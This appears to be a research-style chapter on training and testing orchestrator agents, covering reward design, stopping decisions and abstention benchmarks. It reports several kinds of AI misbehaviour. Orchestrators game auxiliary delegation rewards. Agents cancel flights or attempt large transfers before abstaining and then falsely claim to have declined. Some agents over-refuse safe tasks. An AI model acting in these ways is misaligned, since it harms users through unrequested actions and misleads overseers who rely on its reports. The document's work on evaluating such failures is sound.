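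Reinforcement learning makes an agent more likely to repeat decisions that led to good results. Suppose a company practises the migration on copies of the old database. A run earns a reward of 1 if every customer's total matches at the end, and 0 otherwise. Each run contains about 400 decisions, and training scores all of them with that single reward.

| | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to the subagent that converts the dates | Says that the day comes first | Doesn't mention the order |
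| Writing the comparison script | Four subagents write four copies | One subagent writes it |
| Reward | 1 | 0 |

If training rewards or penalizes every decision in a run according to the run's outcome, it will encourage the orchestrator to order four copies of a script when a run that did so succeeds, and discourage it from ordering one when a run that did so fails. This error averages out over enough runs, because some wasteful runs fail and some economical ones succeed, but each run takes hours, so collecting enough of them is slow.

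It also isn't clear which agent should change after run B, because the subagent misread the dates but the orchestrator never told it the order. This is the credit assignment problem, and *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) explains why it is especially hard for orchestrators. If an orchestrator creates a subagent and the job succeeds, the trajectory doesn't show whether it would have succeeded without the subagent. Contributions are also very uneven, since one message pointing out a fatal flaw can make a run of 1,500 steps succeed.

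Waiting until the end of a run for the reward also uses many tokens. *Before the Rollout Ends*, a September 2026 study of coding agents, stopped the agent's runs partway during training and scored the unfinished work against rubrics from a teacher model. The trained agent solved 51.6% of the software repairs in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 49.7% after training on complete runs, and training used 52.7% fewer tokens. The reward comes sooner with this method, but it still covers the whole run so far rather than a single decision.

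### Kimi K2.5: training only the orchestrator

Moonshot AI trained its model Kimi K2.5 to direct subagents using a method called Parallel-Agent Reinforcement Learning. The technical report *Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026) explains that only the orchestrator learns. The subagents are copies of earlier versions of the model, and the orchestrator treats their answers like any other tool result. Subagents can still make mistakes, but they don't change during training, so the orchestrator can learn what to expect from them. To save computation, training starts with small subagents and moves to larger ones later.

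The reward for an answer *y* to a task *x* has three terms:

$$r(x,y)=\lambda_1\, r_{\text{parallel}}+\lambda_2\, r_{\text{finish}}+r_{\text{perf}}(x,y).$$

| Term | What it rewards | Why the team included it |
|---|---|---|
| *r*<sub>perf</sub> | A good final answer | This is the actual objective |
| *r*<sub>parallel</sub> | Creating subagents | An orchestrator that gets poor results from its first attempts at delegation may settle into doing everything alone |
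| *r*<sub>finish</sub> | Subagents completing their subtasks | An orchestrator could collect the second reward by creating many subagents with nothing useful to do |

The third term doesn't completely prevent delegation for show, because a subagent can complete a pointless subtask. The team therefore reduces λ<sub>1</sub> and λ<sub>2</sub> to zero over the course of training, so that by the end only the quality of the answer is rewarded. Zhang notes that nobody has a theory of how fast to do this. The orchestrator may go back to working alone if the extra rewards disappear too abruptly, or learn to exploit them if they stay too long.

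The team also limits each run by its critical steps, a count based on the critical path. A run consists of stages. In each stage *t*, the orchestrator takes *S*<sub>main</sub> steps, usually one, and may start a group of subagents that work in parallel. Only the slowest subagent counts:

$$\text{CriticalSteps}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(S_{\text{main}}^{(t)}+\max_i S_{\text{sub},i}^{(t)}\Big).$$

If each of the 120 customers with mismatched totals in the earlier example takes five steps to investigate, one subagent needs 1 + 600 = 601 critical steps. Twelve subagents with ten customers each need 1 + 50 = 51. If one subagent gets 65 customers and the other eleven get five each, the count is 1 + 325 = 326, so an uneven split saves far fewer steps. Adding subagents doesn't lower the count unless it shortens the longest piece of work.

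However, critical steps measure only time. All three versions involve about 600 steps of subagent work, and a firm with a $200 budget pays for all of them, so a controller for the migration would need a separate cost term.

The training tasks never told the model to delegate. Many required searching numerous independent sources or reading very long documents, so an agent working alone would run out of steps. The trained system did better than the same model working alone:

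| Benchmark | Single agent | Orchestrator with subagents |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp (hard-to-find facts on the web) | 60.6% | 78.4% |
| WideSearch (collecting many items from the web) | 72.7% | 79.0% |
| Moonshot's internal test of large parallel jobs | 41.6% | 58.3% |

On WideSearch, it also reached target scores 3 to 4.5 times as fast. But much of the gain on BrowseComp may come from keeping each agent's context short. A single agent that discarded its history when its context overflowed scored 74.9%, only 3.5 points below the full team.

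These comparisons also don't include the same model prompted to orchestrate without this training, so they can't separate the effect of training from the effect of using several agents. Accuracy and the amount of parallel work both rose steadily during training, which is better evidence of learning. Moonshot released a newer model, *Kimi K3* (2026), in July.

### Trying different decisions from the same point

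Kimi K2.5's training still scores a whole run by its final answer. Liu and colleagues isolate individual decisions by returning to a point in a run and trying a different decision there. In each round, their orchestrator, E3-Orch, proposes a milestone, plans the subtasks and their dependencies, assigns the subtasks to agents, and uses the results to choose the next milestone. These agents, like Kimi's subagents, stay fixed during training.

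Suppose the orchestrator has exported the records and found duplicate customers. One branch sets "load the records" as the next milestone, and another sets "merge the duplicates". Training continues each branch several times. If the task succeeds in one of four runs with the loading milestone and in all four with the merging milestone, the earlier steps can't explain the difference, because both branches share them. Chance still could, since the later steps vary. Other branches keep the same milestone and change only the plan for reaching it.

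Each milestone or plan then gets three rewards:

- The performance reward depends on how many of the runs that followed it succeeded.
- The cost reward compares the cost of the later work with the average for alternatives tried from the same point.
- The completeness reward is 1 if the decision has the right format and the system can execute it, and 0 otherwise.

The performance reward accounts for small samples. With *k* successes in *n* runs, it is the probability that the decision's true success rate, ψ<sub>1</sub>, exceeds that of an imaginary decision that failed all *n* times, ψ<sub>0</sub>:

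$$R_{\text{perf}}=P(\psi_1>\psi_0),\quad \psi_1\sim\text{Beta}(k+1,\,n-k+1),\quad \psi_0\sim\text{Beta}(1,\,n+1).$$

The Beta distributions describe which success rates are plausible given the results, starting from the assumption that all rates are equally likely. One success in one run gives a reward of 0.83, and four in four give 0.996, although the success rate is 100% in both cases. A decision that succeeds in two of four runs gets 0.92, more than one that succeeds in its only run. The reward therefore measures the strength of the evidence that a decision can work, which differs somewhat from how often it works.

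"Completeness" also covers only required fields, valid dependencies and assignments to agents that exist. A migration plan with no step for comparing the totals could still get full marks for completeness, and only the performance reward would penalise the omission.

E3-Orch scored highest on all seven benchmarks, which covered mathematics, simulated physical tasks and research. It beat the strongest alternative by 0.7 to 3.8 points and was 1.16 to 1.59 times as efficient by a measure that includes execution cost. It could also use agents it first encountered during testing, because it reads a description of each agent's abilities, price and tools.

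Branching needs many extra runs and an environment that can return to an earlier state. A company can reset a copy of a database, but it can't take back emails it has sent to customers.

Changing less at a time can make the comparison more precise. *COLLATOR* (2026) changes one field of an orchestration plan, runs both versions and credits that field with the difference in reward. *Learning Latency-Aware Orchestration for Multi-Agent Systems* (Shi, Zheng and Lou, 2026) attributes delay to individual steps without rerunning anything. Its system, LAMaS, penalises each step in proportion to the duration of the longest chain that passes through it. In the nine-hour migration, the export is on the critical path and gets the full penalty. The comparison script's longest chain takes five hours, so it gets five-ninths of the penalty.

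### Learning from verified runs

A developer can avoid much of this difficulty by training the orchestrator to imitate successful runs. *Training the Orchestrator* (Mangannavar, Dugar and colleagues, 2026) does this for a system that turns a request in ordinary language into a formal planning problem. A conventional planner searches for a plan, and a validator checks whether the plan reaches the stated goal. If either step fails, the orchestrator chooses one of 21 repair agents, such as one that fixes syntax or one that removes invented facts, and the system tries again.

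GPT-5-mini first acted as the orchestrator on many problems. The researchers kept only the runs that ended in a valid plan and filtered them further with a judging model. This left about 12,000 to 15,000 examples, each pairing a situation with the agent chosen for it. They then trained a small model to reproduce these choices. Fixed rules handle three easy cases: starting from an empty or broken problem, repairing a syntax error, and stopping once the plan is valid.

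The resulting orchestrator, HALO, matched or exceeded GPT-5-mini's success rate and came within three percentage points of the stronger Gemini 3 Flash. Orchestration costs fell from $0.18 to $0.004 per task.

A run can succeed despite a useless detour, just as run A succeeded despite the four scripts, so Mangannavar and colleagues go too far when they describe each accepted run as a series of demonstrably correct decisions. The validator also can't check whether the formal goal matches what the user wanted. But imitation needs no practice runs by the new model, so it is attractive wherever a reliable check and a capable teacher already exist.

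Reinforcement learning can sometimes correct habits that remain after imitation training. In one example from *T1* (2026), an agent had to build an old graphics program whose usual download site no longer offered the file. The version trained only by imitation identified the problem and named the remedy in its final report, but it kept retrying the same site. Error pages overflowed its context, and half of its turns achieved nothing. After reinforcement learning, the agent switched to another site and finished the task. This run had looser limits, but the agent stayed within the original ones.

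That is a single chosen example, and the benefit may depend on having enough turns. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) found that the advantage of agents trained this way shrank as their turn limits tightened, and sometimes disappeared or reversed. A controller trained with generous limits may therefore be a poor choice for a migration with a strict turn limit.

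### Learning when to stop

Zhang divides an orchestrator's work into five decisions: when to create a subagent, whom to give a task, what to communicate, how to combine results and when to stop. Zhang surveyed 84 works up to May 4, 2026, and found none that explicitly trained the stopping decision by reinforcement learning. The systems stopped at a fixed limit or when something outside the orchestrator, such as a checker, signalled success. Some were indirectly rewarded for finishing sooner. For example, *Multi-Agent Collaboration via Evolving Orchestration* (2025) lowered the orchestrator's final reward as total computation increased.

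LAMaS trains a stopping decision, but not by reinforcement learning. Shi and colleagues first train the orchestrator and freeze it. They then run every agent in its plans to the end and record what the system would have answered at each earlier point. The reward combines correctness, time and money, so they can calculate the advantage of stopping after *k* agents instead of running all *N*:

$$\Delta_k=R_k-R_N.$$

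Suppose a correct answer adds 1 to the reward and each second subtracts 0.01. The system has the right answer at 12 seconds, after three of its five agents have run, for a reward of 0.88. The full run gives the same answer at 40 seconds, for a reward of 0.60, so stopping early gains 0.28. If the early answer were wrong, its reward would be −0.12, and stopping early would lose 0.72 compared with the full run.

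A small network learns to predict this difference from the share of agents that have finished, how much their answers agree, and the question. This is supervised learning, much like training GainCtrl to predict remaining gains. Complete runs provide the correct prediction for every stopping point, so training doesn't have to work out how much each decision contributed to the final result.

On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, LAMaS answered 93.7% correctly in an average of 11.7 seconds. The fastest of three other trained multi-agent systems took 32.3 seconds and scored 93.3%. LAMaS saves time by planning better as well as stopping earlier. Agreement between agents is weaker evidence that an answer is correct when they share the same mistakes.

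Complete runs don't always provide such clear labels. *StopLoss* (2026) trains a monitor to abandon runs that are likely to fail, based on their three most recent actions and results. It labels every moment of a failed run "abort" for training, including sensible early steps before anything went wrong. It then sets the threshold for stopping separately.

*Learning Multi-Agent Orchestration* (November 2026) begins to fill the gap that Zhang identified, using almost exactly the design Zhang had proposed. It makes stopping one of the orchestrator's actions. Calling agent *j* gives a reward of −λ*c<sub>j</sub>*, where *c<sub>j</sub>* is the cost of the call. Stopping ends the run and gives a reward between 0 and 1 for the work collected so far. To maximise the total reward, a policy has to learn when another call is worth its cost.

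E3-Orch's orchestrator also decides when to finish, but it learns this only indirectly, because its training directly rewards only milestones and plans. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train single agents that have an explicit action for ending the task. The prompt states the remaining budget, and the agents adapted to budgets and environments they weren't trained on. *One Policy, Any Budget* (2026) similarly trains an agent to ration a given number of web searches. Reinforcement learning research now covers stopping, but there is still much less evidence about it than about delegation.

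### Calculating decisions in advance

Some control problems need no training. Suppose a company migrates thousands of databases and has records of how failed loads turned out. Retrying a load costs $1, while having a model diagnose and fix the problem costs $6. A retry works 40% of the time after one failure, but only 5% of the time after two in a row.

The company can calculate the best policy by working backwards. After two failures, diagnosing at once costs $6, while retrying first costs 1 + 0.95 × 6 = $6.70 on average, so the agent should diagnose. After one failure, retrying first costs 1 + 0.6 × 6 = $4.60 on average, so the agent should retry. The company can therefore set the retry limit from its own records instead of guessing.

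The general method is dynamic programming. If *V*(*s*) is the lowest expected cost of finishing from state *s*, then

$$V(s)=\min_a\Big[c(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')\Big],$$

where *c*(*s*, *a*) is the cost of action *a* and *P* gives the probability of each next state. This is Bellman's equation, and it gives its name to the Bellman language models of Vatsa and Eiers (2026), in *Solving the Recurring Decisions of LLM Agents*. Their method has four steps:

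1. Simple rules read each past conversation as a series of states that keep only the facts the decision depends on.
2. The system counts how often each action leads to each outcome, and what it costs.
3. A standard algorithm calculates the best action in each state.
4. Ordinary code carries out those actions. When the state is new or the code can't supply the wording, the language model takes the turn.

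The method works only if states recur. Vatsa and Eiers examined 1,721 simulated telecom-support conversations. Nearly every conversation contained messages the agent had never sent before, but just 69 decision states covered the whole set, and the last 179 conversations added no new ones.

In one example, a customer can't send picture messages. Roaming is off in 75% of past cases and takes one turn to check. Airplane mode is on in 50% and also takes one turn. The network setting is wrong in 50% but takes two turns. The policy first checks the fault with the highest probability per turn, so it starts with roaming, then airplane mode, then the network setting. Over eight past cases, this order takes 21 customer turns, while the other five orders take 22 to 30.

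The table shows results on 114 telecom tasks that the researchers drew at random after freezing the controller:

| Agent | Tasks solved | Model calls per conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B alone | 33 | 20.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, trained on successful conversations by Claude Opus 5.5 | 100 | 17.6 |
| Qwen3.8-27B with the calculated policy | 109 | 1.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 alone | 110 | 16.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with the calculated policy | 112 | 0.25 |

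Training made Qwen much more accurate, but it still called the model on every turn. The calculated policy cut Opus 5.5's cost per conversation from $0.49 to about $0.01.

Little of this success came from calculating the best order. On a different set of 114 tasks, Qwen solved 102 with the calculated order, 103 with the order in the support guide and 97 with a random order. When Qwen failed without the code, it was usually because it handed the customer to a person before trying every check. The code prevented these early handoffs, so an ordinary checklist enforced by the harness would probably have done nearly as well.

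Calculation mattered more in a test of ordering stock under uncertain demand. The calculated policy made no model calls and scored 0.625, compared with 0.538 for the best published method. About half of its advantage over a standard ordering rule came from better decisions, and the rest came from better forecasts. In sorting failed software tests, however, a simple rule of rerunning the test once and then asking a person did about as well. The rule cost $13.23 per failure and the calculated policy cost $14.16, a difference that could be due to chance.

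The telecom customers were also language models, and real customers may be less predictable. The method did not improve results on two retail benchmarks, where the agent alone already solved most tasks.

### Advising an agent or overruling it

A controller can give its decision to the model as advice or carry it out itself. In the telecom tests, putting the calculated order and procedures in Qwen's prompt raised its score from 31 to 69 tasks out of 114. Adding the exact wording of every message raised it to 99. Running the same policy as code raised it to 102 and cut model calls from about 19 to 5 per conversation.

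Advice worked much worse for stopping. Vatsa and Eiers built a controller for a Qwen coding agent that fixed bugs in SymPy, a mathematics program. When the controller only suggested stopping, the agent followed 6.5% of the suggestions. In the main tests, the controller submitted the work itself.

The low figure shows that a developer can't assume an agent will stop just because the controller advises it to. But the figure comes from one model on one kind of work, and the agent may sometimes have been right to continue.

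Enforcement also prevents the agent from correcting the controller's mistakes, such as misreading the log and submitting the migration with 40 invoices missing. These mistakes are a real risk, because the rules that read the telecom conversations correctly judged whether the problem was fixed on only 95.7% of turns. An enforced stop is safest when it depends on something the harness can measure exactly, such as money spent, or on a reliable completion check.

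Even enforced stopping did little to raise the SymPy agent's success rate. The agent solved 19 of 63 runs with it and 14 when running alone, a difference that could be chance. It also solved 19 with a simple rule that stopped it at the first passing test, though it used more tokens. The hard part was writing the repair, and the controller's state determined the content of only 15% to 22% of the agent's turns.

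### Choosing a kind of control

The methods differ in what they can handle, what they cost and how easily a person can check them:

| Control | Flexibility | Cost | Ease of inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written code | Handles only cases that somebody foresaw | Programming time, then almost nothing per decision | A programmer can read every rule |
| Prompted model | Can improvise | No training, but a model call for every decision | The instructions are readable, but they don't determine what the model will do |
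| Trained model | Can adapt to new situations, less reliably when they differ from its training | Many examples or practice runs, then a call for every decision, possibly to a small model | People have to infer its policy from tests |
| Calculated policy | Chooses only among listed actions and leaves new states to a model | Records and programming time, then almost nothing for each decision it covers | A person can read each decision with its probabilities and costs |

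A calculated policy is also easy to revise. If the cost of diagnosing a failed load drops from $6 to $2, the company can change that number and solve the problem again. A trained controller would need more training, unless it takes prices as an input, as E3-Orch does. But a readable policy can still be based on a poor description of the situation. If the state doesn't record whether a load failed because of duplicates or a dropped connection, every entry in the policy may look reasonable while the agent retries loads that can't succeed.

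The small firm will migrate its records only once, so it has no reason to train a controller or compute a policy. Vatsa and Eiers estimate that a $1,000 controller would pay for itself after about 2,100 telecom conversations by saving $0.48 on each. The firm should use a prompted model for the unfamiliar problems and ordinary code for the budget and for comparing totals.

A company that runs thousands of migrations could calculate when to retry and train a small orchestrator on runs that passed the comparison. It should still write some rules by hand, such as the one that keeps the invoicing program on the old database until the totals match.

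## How are control policies tested?

A company that has trained or calculated a controller needs to know whether it makes good decisions. The obvious test, counting finished jobs, can miss bad decisions that happen to turn out well. Suppose two controllers run the same practice migration, and both find a customer with two different balances. One asks which balance is right, and the other guesses correctly. The final databases are identical, so a test that compares only the databases gives both controllers full marks.

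Guessing can even score higher. If nobody in the test answers questions, the first controller never finishes and scores 0, while guessing between two balances scores 0.5 on average. A developer who trains a controller on that score will teach it to guess.

*Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes this problem in several well-known benchmarks. In the database tasks of AgentBench, an agent that correctly guesses a missing record number scores the same as one that checked it. In WebArena, a set of website tasks, extra checks use up some of the agent's limited steps. The paper also cites research on web-agent tests that gave a score of zero both to an agent that declined a task and to one that leaked a user's credit card details. On τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, an agent that returned only empty responses scored 38%, more than GPT-4o, presumably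 because some tasks required no change to the records.

### Pairs of tasks that differ in one detail

A better test also includes jobs that the agent shouldn't finish. In *AGENTABSTAIN*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) generated 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments. Each pair consists of a task the agent should complete and a version in which a single change to the request, the data or the tools means the agent should refuse or ask for clarification.

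The change is one of eight kinds. The agent can detect the first five before it starts and discovers the last three while working. The examples below are from the migration. The last column gives the share of pairs on which a model got both versions right, averaged over 17 models.

| Trigger | Example | Both versions right |
|---|---|---|
| Missing parameter | The request doesn't name the new database | 51% |
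| Ambiguous action | "Clear out the old accounts" could mean archiving or deleting them | 39% |
| Conflicting constraints | The owner wants every account moved and closed accounts left out | 33% |
| High stakes | The request would delete the only copy of the records | 36% |
| Insufficient tools | No tool can write to the new database | 67% |
| Tool failure | The tool that compares totals stops working | 56% |
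| Conflicting evidence | Two records give different balances for one customer | 28% |
| Emergent risk | The agent finds that the payroll program also uses the old database | 55% |

The main score, paired accuracy, gives credit for a pair only if the agent gets both versions right. An agent that always acts therefore scores 0%, because it fails every version in which it should hold back. An agent that always refuses also scores 0%. If an agent ignores the task and acts with probability *p*, its expected score is

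$$p(1-p) \le \tfrac{1}{4},$$

with the maximum at *p* = ½. To do reliably better than 25%, an agent has to tell the two versions apart.

In about half the pairs, the agent's task is to change something, such as sending an email or deleting a file. For these, code checks the record of tool calls for the action, and a judging model (GPT-5.4) grades the agent's final message. To pass the version in which it should abstain, the agent must withhold the action and tell the user that it is declining or needs an answer. In the other pairs, the task is only to provide information, so the judging model alone grades the result.

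| Model | Acts when it should | Abstains when it should | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 59.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 59.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% | 43.6% | 39.7% |
| Average of 17 models | 80.6% | 59.1% | 45.7% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest score, but its lead over Claude Opus 4.7 could easily be due to chance. A score of 59.5% is better than it sounds, since an agent that was right 77% of the time on each version independently would score about the same. Gemini too often acts when it shouldn't, while Opus fails to act on almost a quarter of the tasks it should do.

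Liu and colleagues conclude that knowing when to abstain is largely independent of general ability. Within each model, success on one version of a pair correlated with success on the other at −0.10 on average. Newer Claude and Gemini models were better at abstaining than their predecessors, by 13 and 22 points respectively, while newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models were better at acting but worse at abstaining.

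The correlation only weakly supports that conclusion, because the acting score partly measures willingness. It records whether the agent went ahead with the required actions, not how well it did the whole job. If the wording of a pair pushes a model to act, the model will tend to pass one version and fail the other, whatever its ability. The changes between generations are better evidence, because they show that developers can improve one skill without improving the other.

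### Acting first and declining afterwards

Agents abstained properly in 59.9% of the runs in which they should have. In another 17.8% they withheld the action but never clearly told the user so, and in 19.7% they went ahead. In the remaining 2.6% (115 runs), they acted and then told the user that they had declined, which Liu and colleagues call post-hoc abstention.

In one task, seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. In another, three models tried to transfer $5 million and failed only because the simulated account held too little. In 74% of the failures where the trigger appeared during the work, the agent had already seen that information in a tool result.

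The newest models in this comparison were GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, but tests of scientific work suggest that later models still err in both directions. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) gave agents an extra answer to choose when the data were insufficient. Claude Opus 5.5 never chose it when the data were intact, but chose it only 59% of the time when the researchers had withdrawn the data. In *NIBench* (2026), which tests agents on brain-imaging research, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each judged 73.1% of scientific claims correctly. Of Opus 5.5's 29 errors, 18 were too certain and 11 too cautious.

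### Other tests of stopping

Two related studies appeared at about the same time as AgentAbstain. In one, as Liu and colleagues describe it, Luo, Wen and Wang adapted existing shopping, command-line and question-answering tests to make some tasks impossible, for example because the shop didn't stock the item. They measured whether agents stopped and how quickly. AgentAbstain doesn't measure speed, although an agent that stops after 200 useless steps costs much more to run than one that stops after two.

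To test a remedy, Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian wrote 120 hazardous scenarios in which the agent lacked a required detail, confirmation of the current state, or the user's approval. They also wrote 24 safe scenarios that supplied whatever was missing. The safety rate is the share of hazardous scenarios in which the agent held back, and the usability rate is the share of safe scenarios in which it did the work.

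Each model ran with no policy, with a written policy in its prompt, and with a checkpoint, which is code that examines each tool call before it runs. The checkpoint looks for missing fields, checks the current state and asks a separate model whether the user has approved the action. The table gives the safety rate, then the usability rate:

| Model | No policy | Written policy | Checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
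| GPT-4o | 53% / 79% | 83% / 4% | 90% / 92% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51% / 92% | 63% / 83% | 88% / 75% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62% / 29% | 76% / 8% | 90% / 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% / 46% | 82% / 63% | 91% / 92% |

Under its written policy, GPT-4o completed only one of the 24 safe scenarios, but a test of safety alone would have counted the policy as a success. The checkpoint did much better, but its three checks match the three kinds of problem in the scenarios, so it would probably do worse on a problem nobody had anticipated. The difference between 92% and 83% is also only two of the 24 safe scenarios.

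A third measure, the informed refusal rate, is the share of stops in which the agent names what is missing. "I can't merge these customers until you tell me which balance to keep" is much more useful than "I can't help with that".

ImpossibleBench makes tasks impossible with contradictory tests. Researchers can also do this by removing a tool. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) describes running several agents on a task, then removing the tools that every successful run used. This is easy to automate, but an agent might still complete the task in a way that none of the successful runs did.

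*A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) argues that tests generally measure either whether an agent stops when it should or whether it causes damage outside the task, but not both. AgentAbstain only partly closes this gap, because its code checks for the specific actions the task concerns. An agent that correctly declined to merge two customer records but deleted a third by mistake could still pass.

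### Testing orchestrators

An orchestrator also has to divide work and combine the results. To measure this separately from a model's other skills, *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) hides part of the task's context from the orchestrator and doesn't let it use tools or answer the task itself. It can only create subagents, choose a model for each from a fixed pool, give them instructions and combine their answers.

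The benchmark has eight tasks with 50 examples each. Three mainly test decomposition: hard mathematics, downloading batches of files, and answering questions about many documents. Three test delegation: reviewing a research paper from several perspectives, finding the cause of a software failure, and a treasure hunt that needs two kinds of subagent. The last two, writing a long survey and filling in a table from web searches, test how well the orchestrator combines results.

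| Orchestrator | Average of all eight tasks | Batch downloads | Cause of a failure | Table from the web |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5 | 87.8 | 10.0 | 38.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.5 | 61.5 | 5.5 | 31.7 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 40.6 | 67.1 | 7.1 | 35.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 38.6 | 55.9 | 3.8 | 29.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 33.1 | 34.3 | 2.0 | 19.1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 32.8 | 36.5 | 8.8 | 12.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 working alone | 23.8 | 40.1 | 3.2 | 7.0 |

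GPT-5.4 came first on six of the eight tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 did better on average with subagents than alone, but worse on batch downloads. Some of its average gain may come from the other models in the pool. The stronger orchestrators, including GPT-5.4, weren't tested alone, so their scores don't show how much delegation helped them.

Gao and colleagues also measured cost and parallelism gain, which is the time the job would take if its steps ran one after another, divided by the time it actually takes. If twelve subagents work in parallel for ten minutes each, and the orchestrator needs three more minutes, the job takes 13 minutes instead of 123, a gain of about 9.5.

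Running more subagents at once didn't guarantee a larger gain. Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot trained to direct subagents in parallel, ran the most at once, but Gemini 3 Flash gained the most while running a moderate number. Kimi also had the second-lowest average score of the ten orchestrators, possibly because SwarmBench's harness differs from the one it was trained in. Higher spending generally went with better results in mathematics and batch downloads, but not in most other tasks.

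A judging model rated each orchestrator's decomposition, delegation and combining of results. Combining was consistently the weakest.

Giving orchestrators written lessons from earlier runs helped on all four tasks tested. With GPT-5.4, the score for finding the cause of a failure rose from 10.0 to 16.4, and the score for long surveys rose from 48.2 to 54.7. But the lessons came from runs on the same benchmark, SwarmBench, so some of the improvement may reflect familiarity with the test.

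SwarmBench also doesn't test the first decision an orchestrator normally makes, which is whether to delegate at all. A model gets no credit for sensibly doing a small job alone.

### Executive functions in Google DeepMind's framework

In March 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a way to test control alongside other mental abilities. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, divide cognition into ten faculties. The aim is to measure how close AI systems are to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means matching the full range of human cognitive abilities. One of the ten faculties is executive functions, which has six parts:

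| Ability | In the migration |
|---|---|
| Setting and maintaining goals | Remembering on Friday that the old database must stay readable |
| Planning | Exporting the records before loading them |
| Inhibitory control | Not rerunning a failed command out of habit |
| Cognitive flexibility | Switching from retrying the load to merging duplicates |
| Conflict resolution | Weighing the Friday deadline against a full check |
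| Working memory | Keeping track of which customer numbers have changed |

Several of a controller's decisions depend on faculties other than executive functions. Calibration and noticing errors belong to metacognition, the knowledge and control of one's own thinking, and splitting a problem into subgoals belongs to problem solving. A high score for executive functions alone would therefore not show that an agent asks for help when it should.

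One proposal is to give AI systems and people the same private tasks and have independent auditors check the tasks and results. The human group would be a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Each system would get a profile showing the percentage of people it outperforms in each faculty.

The framework is a plan for testing and includes no scores for real systems. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced a public competition to build the tests the framework needs. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still have to show how a weakness in one faculty affects real work. Percentiles are also limited, because an agent could plan better than 90% of people and still make too many mistakes to work on live billing records without supervision.

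### The harness's effect on scores

Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, including its built-in tools, because that is what people use. But a model can then look more or less capable depending on the software around it.

Arjmandi (2026), in *Harness or Model?*, measured this effect on 80 private programming tasks. Each of two models ran in its own company's harness and in deepagents, a neutral harness that works with models from several companies:

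| Model | Tasks | Company's harness | Neutral harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | All 80 | 48.8% | 50.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61 changes to existing software | 37.7% | 46.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19 contest problems | 84.2% | 60.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | All 80 | 55.6% | 54.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 61 changes to existing software | 41.8% | 40.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 19 contest problems | 100% | 100% |

The averages are nearly equal, but with Opus 4.8, one harness did much better on contest problems and the other did much better on software maintenance. A company that tested only contest problems would have picked the wrong harness for maintaining its software. Arjmandi divided the tasks this way after seeing the results, so the pattern needs a new test. The selected tasks also included an unusually high share on which the two companies' systems had disagreed.

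The harness affected stopping more clearly. Arjmandi cancelled any run that reached 20 minutes. Opus 4.8 reached that limit in 32 of 160 runs with the neutral harness and in one run with Anthropic's. Across the whole study, 22 of the 81 cancelled runs had already produced code that passed the hidden tests. Those 22 runs count as successes in a test of programming, but they also show a control problem, because the agent failed to detect that it had finished.

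Even the cost comparison was difficult. Based on recorded usage, the neutral harness cost 1.3 to 1.6 times as much per solved task with Opus 4.8. But 58 runs on the Anthropic account left no usage record, so the ratio could be from 0.7 to 2.3, depending on which harness incurred the missing costs. An earlier version of the paper reported 2.6 because its software had counted some tokens twice.

### What a replayed trajectory can't show

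Live runs are expensive, so researchers often test a new controller on recorded runs. At each step, they show the controller the history so far and compare its choice with the recorded one. *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation* (2026) notes that this test assumes the agent stays on the recorded path. The history may also leave out the agent's reasoning, which would normally influence its next choice.

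Suppose the recorded agent reran the failed load three times, and the new controller would merge the duplicate customers after the first failure. The record contains no result for that merge. Scoring the merge as wrong because it differs from the record would penalise what is probably the better decision. The same paper proposes adding the agent's own reasoning to the history whenever its action matches the record. This makes the history more realistic, but it still can't show the result of a different action.

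A tester can see how a new controller would act partway through a recorded run by repeating the recorded actions up to that point in a live copy of the environment, then letting the controller take over. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) uses this method to train coding agents. *From Trajectories to Prefixes* (2026) also uses it for training, and checks that the environment has returned to the recorded state. Without this check, a database that has changed since the recording could make a good decision look bad.

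Replaying recorded attempts is enough to test some decisions. GainCtrl could cut recorded attempts short because the records showed how each one ended. The same records couldn't show whether a controller should continue past the last recorded step.

### Judging models and synthetic tasks

When a model grades the results, its own errors and preferences affect the score. *K-Bench* (2026), a test based on real scientific requests, used three models as judges, including GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also being tested. GPT-5.6 Sol scored its closest rival, Claude Opus 5, 1.8 points lower than the other two judges did. That could be bias or just stricter marking, but a judge that wasn't also being tested would avoid this ambiguity.

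GPT-5.4 was both AgentAbstain's judge and one of the models tested. The check on tool calls limits the harm this could do to the results. In 115 runs, the agent acted and then claimed to have declined. The judge alone would have accepted 98 of those claims, but the record of tool calls showed that they were false.

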